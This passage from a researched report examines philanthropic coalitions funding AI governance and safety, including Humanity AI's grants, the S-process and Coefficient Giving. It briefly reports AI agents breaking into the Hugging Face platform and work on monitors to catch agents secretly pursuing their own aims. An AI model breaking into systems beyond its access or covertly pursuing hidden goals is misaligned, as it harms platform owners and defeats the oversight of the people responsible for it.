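It's unclear how much of the $200 million was new. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) calls it money the foundations had "collectively committed". The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) describes a coalition formed to invest $200 million, and Beasley's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (2023) reports that the group "will invest" at least that much. But the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten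 Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* states that members were "already investing" more than $200 million in the coalition's priorities.

If MacArthur's account is accurate, the $200 million announcement mostly added up grants that the foundations had already planned or made, so we can learn little from the total about whether the coalition increased spending. Harris and Deb's estimate of governance and policy grants from all US foundations over six years, though probably incomplete, was only half as much. Ten foundations could reach $200 million by including grants for beneficial uses of AI, by counting several years of future payments, or both.

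These announcements don't include enough detail to trace the pledge to payments. MacArthur's announcement doesn't divide the total between the members, list any grants or give an end date. An outsider could search the foundations' tax returns for grants related to AI but would have to guess which ones the members had counted toward the pledge. A grant to a newspaper that covers AI might count in full, in part or not at all. Even a rough shared list of grants would answer most of these questions.

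The pledge may still have been useful. The ten foundations agreed to form a network to coordinate new grants, which costs little and could stop them from duplicating each other's work. By announcing the pledge beside the vice president, they also showed other foundations that AI was a respectable subject for grants. These benefits don't depend on new money, but they are hard to measure. The administration whose priorities the foundations adopted left office in January 2025, and Ford and MacArthur have since joined Humanity AI, which has a larger pledge.

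### Current AI

Current AI is a grantmaking organisation launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, and its initial $400 million was to come from governments and companies as well as foundations. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists the French government, Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, part of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* adds Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria.

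The money is meant for AI "public goods", such as open-source software and datasets that companies haven't collected. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* mentions datasets for healthcare and the media. Much of this is closer to building public alternatives to commercial AI than to overseeing AI companies, so not all of the $400 million is governance funding.

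Google and Salesforce both sell AI products and could benefit from better public datasets. Their involvement doesn't make the work less useful to others, but they are unlikely to want to pay for investigations of their own conduct. Who chooses the grants therefore matters more when a coalition relies heavily on company money.

Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) calls the $400 million an endowment, while Current AI calls it an investment. A charity usually invests its endowment and spends only part of it each year, which at 5% would be $20 million. If Current AI instead spent the whole sum over five years, it could make grants of $80 million a year, more than 20 times the European AI & Society Fund's budget.

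Backers announced these amounts at a summit, so the figures don't show how much Current AI has since received or granted. As of 2026, Current AI is a nonprofit with three branches, one of which makes grants, according to the grant-search site Granted AI. Several governments are involved, so some payments may depend on annual budgets and changes of leadership, which don't affect foundations in the same way.

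### The four coalitions compared

The sums in this table aren't directly comparable, since some are completed grants and others are promises.

| Coalition | Members | Money raised or announced | Money awarded | Published evaluation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative** | Luminate, Reid Hoffman, Knight and Hewlett | $26 million | About $23 million to 39 grantees, 2017–2022 | Outside evaluation based on documents, a survey and 30 interviews | Ended in 2022 |
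| **European AI & Society Fund** | 18 foundations | €10 million in 18 months from mid-2024 | €13.6 million since 2020 | Summary of grantees' own reports | Active, with a €3.5 million budget and a strategy until 2030 |
| **2023 pledge** | Ten US foundations | More than $200 million, probably including existing grants | Unclear | None known | Unclear; at least two members have joined Humanity AI |
| **Current AI** | France and other governments, foundations, Google and Salesforce | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion | Unclear | None known | Active |

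## What has the $500 million Humanity AI coalition done so far?

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations, awarded $8 million from its pooled fund in its first 14 months and invited applications for another $10 million. Its members also make their own grants under the pledge, but they don't seem to have published a total. Most of the pooled money supports work on AI's effects on communities, schools, jobs and culture, and very little goes to work on the most advanced models.

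### Members, priorities and structure

The coalition launched on 14 October 2025, the date on the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network lead it, according to The Star's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with US$500mil* (2025). The other members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment.

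Six of the ten also took part in the $200 million pledge of 2023: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. The newcomers include Mellon and Doris Duke, which support the arts and humanities, and Lumina, which works on higher education. Their arrival probably helps explain why the coalition's priorities include culture and education, which were not among the five priorities adopted in 2023.

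Members must make grants in at least one of five areas, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reports. The MacArthur Foundation describes them roughly as follows:

- **Democracy:** protecting rights and freedoms as AI spreads.
- **Education:** using AI in the interests of all students.
- **Humanities and culture:** protecting artists' work from theft and strengthening their ownership rights.
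- **Labour and the economy:** using AI to improve people's work instead of replacing them.
- **Security:** holding those who build and deploy AI to high standards, in products from driverless cars to automated lending.

A member can therefore keep its promise without funding any AI governance. A foundation that paid only for artists to experiment with AI would probably qualify.

Humanity AI combines aligned grants, which members make themselves, with a pooled fund. Members planned to begin the aligned grants in autumn 2025, and the pool was to start making grants in 2026. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, an established charity, holds the pooled money and employs the staff. Members have not announced how much of the $500 million will go to the pool and how much to their own grants.

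The pledge averages $10 million a year for each member, which is a small commitment for the largest of them. The Ford Foundation, for example, has a $16 billion endowment and must pay out roughly $800 million a year, so $10 million would be a little over 1% of its giving. Smaller members may contribute much less than the average.

The pool made its first grants before it had a permanent head. Beth Goldberg became executive director in late July 2026, according to the Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). She had spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free, open-source technology. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, she worked with residents and elected officials on a large digital town hall that used AI.

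### The grants of May 2026

On 12 May 2026 the coalition announced "more than $18 million" in pooled grants, with $8 million for 12 organisations and $10 million for a future open call. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* has the fullest list. The labels in the last column are approximate because several groups do more than one kind of work.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Kind of work |
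|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society, with the Digital Public Library of America | $3 million | AI Civics, a programme to give communities a say in how AI is built and used | Public education and organising |
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government | Research |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Analysis and public discussion of AI issues facing the US and the world | Research |
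| Distributed AI Research Institute | $500,000 | Connecting researchers who work with communities | Research |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for harms from AI and other digital technology | Research |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint research by academics, civil society, industry and media | Research |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights work with legislators and regulators | Law and policy |
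| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding the technology industry accountable for its economic effects | Law and policy |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Training and connecting journalists who report on AI | Journalism |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges adopting AI, especially those with few resources | Education |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art and technology about how people remember | Culture |

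The $8 million consists of ten $500,000 grants and $3 million for AI Civics. The 12 recipients are the ten organisations that received those grants, plus Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America.

Ten organisations received $500,000 each, but Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, reports 12 such grants totalling $8 million, plus another $3 million for AI Civics. Twelve such grants would total only $6 million, and an extra $3 million would bring the whole announcement to $21 million rather than $18 million. The wording of the Mellon Foundation's release of the same name (2026) may have caused the confusion, because it mentions the $8 million and then adds that Humanity AI "will also support AI Civics". The release also names only nine of the ten organisations that received $500,000, leaving out the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice.

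The exact figure for AI Civics is probably $3.1 million. Data & Society (2026) reported receiving $2 million, and the Digital Public Library of America received $1.1 million, according to a notice from Japan's National Diet Library. The $3.1 million figure would also explain why the foundations wrote "more than" $18 million.

Research accounts for $2.5 million of the $8 million, law and policy for $1 million, and journalism, education and culture for $500,000 each. No grant is specifically for a lawsuit. AI Civics is the largest item, at more than a third of the total. Data & Society will run it for two years, starting in libraries and then looking for partners among unions, faith groups and schools. It wants people to know how to influence local decisions about AI, and hopes to lay the groundwork for a national civic coalition. Meg Young, who leads the programme, said that students, families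 and workers often feel that nobody has consulted them about AI.

Seven months is too short to expect much from these grants. AI Civics could meet its own goals if, for example, library users persuaded a city to publish a list of the AI systems it uses. However, attendance at library events would be much easier to count than changes in local decisions. The members didn't explain in their grant announcements how the coalition will measure results, although the evaluators of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had advised future coalitions to settle this before making grants.

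### The $10 million open call

The open call ran from 10 September to 21 October 2026. That gave applicants about six weeks, a short time for groups new to the subject, which the coalition particularly wanted to attract. As of early December, Humanity AI doesn't appear to have announced any awards, which is unsurprising so soon after the deadline.

The call covers education, labour and the economy, and culture. It leaves out democracy and security, the other two of the coalition's five areas. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* asks for work that communities lead themselves, and gives three broad approaches:

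- Shaping the rules for AI. Teachers might hold an assembly to write guidelines for their schools, or workers might organise for enforceable standards.
- Building AI on a community's own terms, including datasets, audits and tests that focus on people whom developers overlook.
- Challenging unwanted AI, such as surveillance at work.

The lead organisation must be a US charity, and the work must focus on US communities. Individuals can apply through a charity that agrees to sponsor them. Grants last up to three years and come in three tiers: $75,000 to $150,000, $150,000 to $500,000, and $500,000 to $1 million. The coalition has not reserved money for any tier, so the $10 million could fund as few as ten grants or as many as 133. Where feasible, it will pay at the start of the grant, which helps small groups that can't afford to hire staff and be reimbursed later.

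Humanity AI's call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools, promote particular tools or do research without community action. These exclusions make its grants more focused on governance than many other AI grants for nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants, which began with $50 million in 2025, leave recipients free to reject AI but weren't set up to help them oppose it. A union that wants to fight automated scheduling would fit Humanity AI's call much better.

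Among projects that rely on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to those using open-weight or open-source models, which anyone can download and run (Humanity AI, 2026). Projects that don't use AI are also eligible. The preference makes sense for a group building a tool, because the group can keep it running even if a company raises prices or withdraws a product. It would make less sense for a group auditing a commercial hiring system, because the group would need to test the closed model itself.

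### How much of the pledge has the coalition used?

The $18 million is 3.6% of the $500 million pledge. The coalition had not yet awarded $10 million of that $18 million when the open call began in September 2026, so completed pooled awards were 1.6% of the pledge. Eleven of the coalition's 60 months had passed by then, and at an even pace it would have committed about $90 million.

These percentages don't measure all spending under the pledge, because they leave out aligned grants. The MacArthur Foundation has announced $10 million of these by itself, more than the pool's entire first round:

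- $2 million each to the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics
- $1 million each to New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth
- $500,000 each to Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group

Adding MacArthur's grants to the $18 million gives $28 million, or 5.6% of the pledge. The true figure is probably higher, since the other nine members may have made aligned grants too. But it isn't always clear which grants count. NISO's *HathiTrust Awarded $5 Million Grant to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a Mellon grant to HathiTrust, a digital library, for AI services that help people search its collection. Mellon might count this grant toward the pledge, since it fits the coalition's work on culture, or treat it as ordinary support for libraries. Packard could face a similar choice over its grants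 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

Payments into the pool could also be counted twice, once by the member and once by the pool.

MacArthur describes the $500 million as "new investments", a stronger promise than in 2023, when it said members were already investing the money. As with the earlier pledge, outsiders can't check this promise without a shared list of grants. They would also need to know what each member spent on AI before October 2025.

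### Should the coalition fund more work on frontier AI?

Only one of the first grantees has described work close to frontier AI. Partnership on AI (2026) said it is working on early assessment of AI agents, as well as the future of work and how to tell what is authentic online. A generous count would also include the grants to AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Pulitzer Center, which could affect frontier companies through policy or reporting. With Partnership on AI's grant, these total $2.5 million, or 31% of the first round. None of the grants is mainly for testing advanced models.

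MacArthur's own grants are somewhat closer to frontier AI. It gave AI Now $2 million for work on national security and AI, and New America $1 million, partly for a global dialogue on shared challenges. The open call is further from frontier AI because it excludes the coalition's security area.

Katy Knight defends the coalition's priorities in *Who Controls AI?*, published by the Siegel Family Endowment, which she runs. She argues that AI's future is a democratic challenge, not a technical problem for engineers to solve. The coalition also cites Pew Research Center surveys in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 55% wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. The surveys support giving the public a larger role, but they don't show whether people would rather have it in schools and workplaces or in decisions about frontier models.

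A stronger argument is that other funders already concentrate on the frontier. In 2026, the 13 safety funders in Manifund's list expect to give more than 18 times the pledge's yearly average. Another $500,000 would make little difference to their field, but it could pay for a labour group's first AI specialists. Humanity AI's members also know unions, libraries, colleges and artists much better than model testing. Local people may find it easier to influence a school board or an employer than a company deciding whether to train a new model.

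However, many important decisions are made before AI reaches a school or workplace. A teachers' assembly can restrict a chatbot in its district, but it can't make the developer test the model for dangerous abilities or delay its release. If a frontier model helped someone carry out a major cyberattack, good local guidelines would offer little protection. A public meeting can decide how much risk is acceptable, but experts have to answer some questions, such as how large the risk is.

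That sort of investigation is expensive. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood Research, which examined how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant. That is four and a half times Humanity AI's first round. The coalition would therefore struggle to contribute much to technical safety work without giving up most of its other grants. It could more easily pay for people to turn technical findings into demands that unions, parents and legislators understand. That work would use its members' strengths and also be relevant to frontier companies.

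A separate concern is that the first round had no open call, and some of its grantees already had support from coalition members. AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center also appear in MacArthur's list of aligned grants, and MacArthur and Ford had helped to start the Distributed AI Research Institute. These may be excellent groups, but pooling money adds less when members already fund the recipients. The open call should help, since it accounts for more than half of the $18 million. By comparison, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative awarded only about 3% of its money through open competition.

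The social-enterprise site Causeartist said that the sums are small compared with spending on AI development, but that coordination among ten foundations gives them more reach. Coordination could well help if members backed the same campaign for several years, or covered a grantee's costs when another member withdrew. There is little evidence so far that they have done either. For now, the clearest benefit is that grantees have money from a source that doesn't sell AI.

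### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, launched in September 2026, is an advocacy alliance separate from Humanity AI, though the two are easily confused. Its members include think tanks, campaign groups, researchers and investors as well as philanthropies, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its co-founders include Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

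The Pro-Human AI Coalition has five areas of work, none of which is grantmaking. It plans to coordinate policy efforts at state, federal and international level, and to design an alternative set of AI technologies that is "safe, open, and fair". It also plans to work with countries other than the US and China, develop campaign messages, and encourage demand for better AI products. On its website, the coalition contrasts itself with the lobbyists of "Big AI".

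Suppose a state legislature were considering a bill on automated hiring. Humanity AI could pay a workers' group to collect evidence and organise its members, while the Pro-Human AI Coalition could try to get dozens of organisations to support the same version of the bill. These approaches could work well together, and the Omidyar Network could connect them because it helps lead Humanity AI and sits on the other coalition's steering committee.

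The Pro-Human AI Coalition is also more international and probably closer to debates about frontier AI. Its members come from four continents and include AI Safety Asia and the AI Whistleblowers Initiative. The Future of Life Institute, which wants strict limits on advanced AI, is on the steering committee. But with more than 50 members, the coalition may struggle to agree on anything as specific as the text of a bill.

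A statement of shared principles on the Future of Life Institute's website suggests how broad such an alliance could become. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network also endorsed it. Support from both left and right could make a proposal harder for legislators to dismiss, but agreeing on principles is much easier than agreeing on who should enforce them and what the penalties should be.

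## How do funders focused on catastrophic risk pool their money?

Most private money for reducing catastrophic risks from AI comes from a few living donors who let specialists choose the grants. These donors can fund the same project even if they disagree about almost everything else, whereas Humanity AI's member institutions have to agree on shared priorities. The donors can therefore give large sums quickly, but a small group of people decides what much of the field can afford to do.

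### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024. Its commitments more than doubled in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. In Manifund's list of safety funders, Coefficient accounts for about 72% of giving in 2025 and about 56% of expected giving in 2026. Its share is falling mainly because Manifund expects Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation to give much more.

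Technical research accounted for more than half of the growth in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that grants for technical safety rose from $46 million to $157 million after the organisation published a detailed list of the research it wanted and simplified its approvals. Its AI giving is on course to almost triple in 2026, although chief executive Alexander Berger cautioned in the same letter, written in March, that it might not increase dramatically that year.

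Coefficient Giving can change course quickly because few people have to agree. Its staff find most grants through their own research rather than applications, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is 20 times the first round of Humanity AI's pooled fund.

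Until recently, Coefficient Giving worked mainly for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. When it dropped the name Open Philanthropy in November 2025, it also turned its programmes into funds that other philanthropists can join. It directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025.

Little of the money from outside donors seems to have gone to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that these donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health. Even if all the rest had gone to AI, they would have supplied at most about 30% of the $519 million that Coefficient committed to AI in 2024 and 2025, and the true share is probably much lower. Coefficient's AI work therefore still depends mainly on one couple, whose stake in Anthropic raises separate questions about independence.

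### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn. It uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process", which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and its round announcements describe. The main steps are:

1. A group applies. To guarantee a place in the round, it must first win a speculation grant, a quick early award from one of several dozen people to whom SFF has given budgets.
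2. The donors agree on four to twelve "recommenders" to read the applications.
3. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good every further dollar would do. The curves usually slope downwards, because a group's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its tenth. Recommenders argue about the applicants and revise their curves.
4. A program simulates the spending. Recommenders take turns giving a small amount, such as $1,000, to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on their own curve.
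5. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs. The donor can then adjust the results and has the final say.

Suppose a donor has $1 million, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and three applicants. Each recommender scores the value of an applicant's first dollar. The score falls by 1 for every $100,000 the applicant receives from anyone, but never below zero. To keep the example simple, the donor gives each recommender a fixed budget.

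| Applicant | Ana's first score | Ben's first score | Grant if each directs $500,000 | Grant if Ana directs $800,000 and Ben $200,000 | Grant if a committee averages their scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 10 | 2 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $280,000 |
| Policy institute | 8 | 8 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $440,000 |
| Training programme | 2 | 10 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |

If Ana and Ben have equal budgets, Ana funds the lab first and Ben funds the training programme first. Once each favourite has $200,000, its funder gives its next dollar a score of 8, the same as the institute's first dollar. Ana and Ben then each split their remaining money between their favourite and the institute, keeping the two scores equal. When the money runs out, each has given the institute $100,000 and would give a score of 6 to the next dollar for either applicant they fund.

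The last column shows how much the method matters. A committee that averaged the scores would give most to the institute, which both recommenders like but neither likes best. The S-process gives more to the lab and the training programme, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded. This suits donors who think the best projects often look odd to most experts. However, a recommender who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it but can't vote it down.

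Recommenders can also gain a little by lying. If Ana pretended that the institute was worthless, she would spend her whole $500,000 on the lab. Ben would still give the institute $150,000, so Ana would get $100,000 more for her favourite and the institute would lose only $50,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has been a recommender in four rounds, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but says they can't do it without being obvious. That is plausible in a small group whose members read each other's reasoning, but less so in a large one.

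### The latest rounds

SFF recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round. It also planned three smaller rounds that year, of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports a total of $34.33 million for the 2025 round, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Speculation grants had already delivered $6.15 million of this. Another $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors.

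Some of the 2025 grants closely resemble the example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, was due about $1.6 million, most of it as a matching pledge. Three recommenders who specialised in protecting freedom directed 97% of that, while the six in the main group directed $46,000. SFF also ran the averaging method as an extra simulated recommender, which accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, a safety research group that several recommenders valued but few put first.

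The donor's choice of recommenders also has large effects. SFF appointed three recommenders to look for work on freedom and three for work on fairness, and expected each trio to direct $2 million to $4 million. The freedom trio directed $14 million and the fairness trio $1.8 million, so appointing people with different priorities didn't give them equal influence. These totals don't show how much went to each subject, because recommenders could fund any applicant.

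### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, opens much the same method to more donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join. Habryka helped design the S-process and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the platform.

Donors can choose projects themselves or rely on the platform's evaluators. When several want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If a donor with $10 million and another with $5 million both want a project to receive $150,000, the first pays $100,000 and the second $50,000. If only the second wants the project to receive more, that donor pays the rest alone. No donor can block another's grant. At the end of a round, donors commit to paying within two months, and the platform bars any who don't.

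Unlike members of an ordinary pooled fund, donors on Lightcone Commons never merge their money or vote on a list of grants. This means they can't be outvoted, as a foundation with one of the 18 seats in the European AI & Society Fund can be. But the platform has no shared strategy, so it may be harder to organise a campaign that needs several donors to support it for years.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges another 3%, with discounts for large donors. An evaluator who directs $2 million would earn $40,000. Payment should attract people who couldn't otherwise spare the time, but it also gives them a reason to tell donors what they want to hear.

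Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The platform is open to many donors, but two of them promised about 60% of the roughly $24 million on his provisional donor list. Tallinn offered $10 million, on the condition that others match it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million.

### Smaller and more specialised pools

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, who make the grants it recommends. It also controls two funds, the Frontier AI Fund and the Digital Minds Fund. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. Manifund forecasts that Longview will direct $350 million in 2026, but it got this figure by doubling the roughly $177 million increase in the total shown on Longview's website during the first half of the year.

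The AI Safety Fund combines money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with gifts from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. It gave more than $5 million to its second group of grantees, 11 in all, chosen from over 100 proposals. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, took over.

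That change weakened the fund's independence. Even without pressure, researchers who depend on the fund may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the companies. The fund is better suited to technical problems that the companies want solved than to investigations of their conduct.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Public officials have less reason than an industry association to protect AI companies, and companies may find it easier to contribute to a government scheme than to a campaigning charity. But the fund depends on the government's priorities, and it is small for this field. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was more than four times as large.

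The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, have issued a call for proposals that is closer to governance. They plan to spend about $10 million on work to help "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) argues that these countries have influence even though the US and China dominate AI development. The middle powers supply parts of the chip industry, and they could test models independently or act as neutral inspectors of an agreement between the US and China.

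Most of these grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis's call closed on 23 October 2026, two days after Humanity AI's open call for the same amount. Few organisations could have made a strong application to both, because Humanity AI wanted projects led by US communities, while Astralis wanted researchers, writers and organisers who could influence governments. Astralis also recruited six specialist advisers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

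### Speed and expertise

The table compares the pools for which the funders have described how long decisions take.

| Pool | Main source of money | Who chooses the grants | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants | Moskovitz and Tuna | Its staff | As little as 12 days |
| SFF's main round | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Recommenders, with the donors' approval | Six to eight months for a round |
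| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Each donor, usually guided by evaluators | About two months after the deadline |
| Middle powers call | Astralis and Macroscopic | The two funders, with six advisers | Up to eight weeks |

An S-process round takes about seven months, similar to the time between Humanity AI's launch and its first pooled grants. To offset this delay, SFF offers speculation grants, which usually arrive within a month of approval.

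Speed matters most to new organisations, which may collapse while they wait for funding. Coefficient's favourite example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was a side project run by students when Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first group had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. A committee of ten foundations might well have turned it down. However, Coefficient chose this example from hundreds of grants, so it doesn't show how often early grants succeed.

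Quick decisions also leave less time to find problems. Coefficient says the steps it removed mainly delayed grants that were clearly above its standard. But the staff who judge a grant clearly good also want to make it, and a second person may not know enough to challenge them.

The S-process has a different problem, which is that it overloads its experts. Mowshowitz reports that recommenders in 2026 faced over 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application if they spent no time in meetings. The main round planned for 12 recommenders, so at 30 hours each they would allocate about $175,000 per hour of work. Mowshowitz spent much longer than 30 hours, sometimes several times as long, but still thought "the process was clearly breaking down". He remains positive about the S-process overall. Lightcone Commons tries to reduce the load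 by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise.

### A small circle with similar views

Some people evaluate applications for more than one pool. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, were recommenders for SFF in 2025 and are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Soares was in SFF's main group, which directed very little to MIRI, so the figures don't suggest that he favoured his own organisation. But in a field this small, evaluators often know the applicants, and some will need grants from each other in later rounds. Newcomers without those connections may have to work harder to seem credible.

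Funders that seek out grantees themselves can miss people they have never heard of. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that a meaningful share of the best grants will be for projects the new fund wouldn't have known to ask for, so it takes applications from anyone at any time. Coefficient has also begun to use open calls more, and its 2025 list of technical priorities led to many of its new grants.

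Shared assumptions are harder to fix than missed applications. These funders tend to believe that AI could soon become far more powerful, with potentially catastrophic results. Coefficient has sped up partly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and the middle powers call is based on the assumption that AI will probably be able to automate AI research within a decade. Progress in 2026 makes those expectations look much more reasonable than before. But if the funders are wrong about which dangers matter most, they could all make the same mistake.

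Coefficient replies that it spreads its bets and that most of its AI work would be worth doing even if progress were slow. Only one of its teams concentrates on very short timelines. SFF responds through its choice of recommenders and its themed rounds, which it says are meant to diversify the groups it funds. These measures probably help with disagreements about tactics, such as whether to favour technical research or legal restrictions. The small sum directed by SFF's fairness trio suggests that they do less for people who think discrimination or workers' rights should come first.

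### Dependence on a few donors

When one donor supplies most of a pool, an organisation that has done nothing wrong can close because that donor changes their mind. SFF's matching pledges are meant to reduce this risk by pushing grantees to find other supporters. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists groups that could use more money than Tallinn gave them. Both measures are sensible, but if the matching money comes from Coefficient or from donors who follow the same advisers, the grantee gains less independence than one would assume from its accounts.

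Coefficient hopes to attract more donors, and its team for working with them grew from two people to ten in 2025. Berger admits in his letter that having more donors could make the organisation more cautious, because unusual grants are harder to defend when they carry several donors' names. He also worries that big funders come to treat grantees like subcontractors. A coalition of endowed foundations faces the same pressure to be cautious from the start, since its members have reputations to protect in many fields. But its grantees' funding is safer in one way, because an endowment can survive a founder's death or loss of interest.

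For now, a group that Coefficient rejects can apply to SFF or Lightcone Commons, where other people will judge its work. This protects the group against one grantmaker's poor judgement, but protects it less if Moskovitz reduces his giving, because he now helps to fund all three.

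## Which changes in AI governance can be credited to philanthropy?

Philanthropy probably helped add rights protections to the EU's AI Act and pass California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced models, but nobody has shown how much difference it made to either. The connection between grants and results is clearest for an outside investigation of OpenAI in 2026, though so far it has done more to inform the public than to change companies' obligations. Groups that depend on grants have also lost important fights, and governments have delayed or weakened some of what they won.

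### How to judge who deserves credit

A grant directly pays for outputs, such as reports, meetings and staff time. An outcome is a change in a law, an institution or a company's conduct. To credit a funder with an outcome, one has to consider what would have happened without the grant.

Suppose a bill had a 60% chance of passing without a funded campaign and a 70% chance with one. The campaign may have been well worth the money, but a funder that claimed credit for the whole law would overstate its contribution tenfold. In practice, these percentages are unknown because nobody can observe the same vote both with and without the campaign.

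Evaluators therefore often use contribution analysis, which breaks the route from grant to result into steps and looks for evidence of each one. TASO's *Contribution analysis* sets four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result:

- There was a plausible account of how the programme would work.
- Its staff did what they had planned.
- Evidence confirms that the expected steps followed.
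- The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either ruled them out or given them their share of the credit.

Kane, Levine and colleagues apply contribution analysis to advocacy in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*. They advise evaluators to set out rival explanations near the start, then draft a claim, look for challenges to it and collect more evidence. The order matters because an evaluator who begins with a funder's success story may look only for facts that fit it.

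Timing alone can limit how much credit a grant deserves. Founders Pledge's grant to the EvalEval Coalition, for example, deserves little credit for the data standard that the US government's AI testing centre adopted, because the coalition had built the standard before the grant.

Even a good contribution analysis can't show what percentage of a law a funder is responsible for. Mayne's *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors* (2019) explains that the method doesn't by itself estimate how much each cause mattered, and he doubts that the question has a numerical answer. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* says that evaluators now use the method in such varied ways that they disagree about which claims it can support.

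No evaluator seems to have published a contribution analysis of the AI Act campaign, SB 53 or the OpenAI investigation. The evidence comes from official records, a few academic studies and the groups' own claims.

### Rights protections in the EU AI Act

Since 2021, the European AI & Society Fund has supported European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other groups working on the AI Act. In April 2023, grantees told the fund that the European Parliament had adopted civil society's positions on biometric identification, emotion recognition, predictive policing and human rights assessments.

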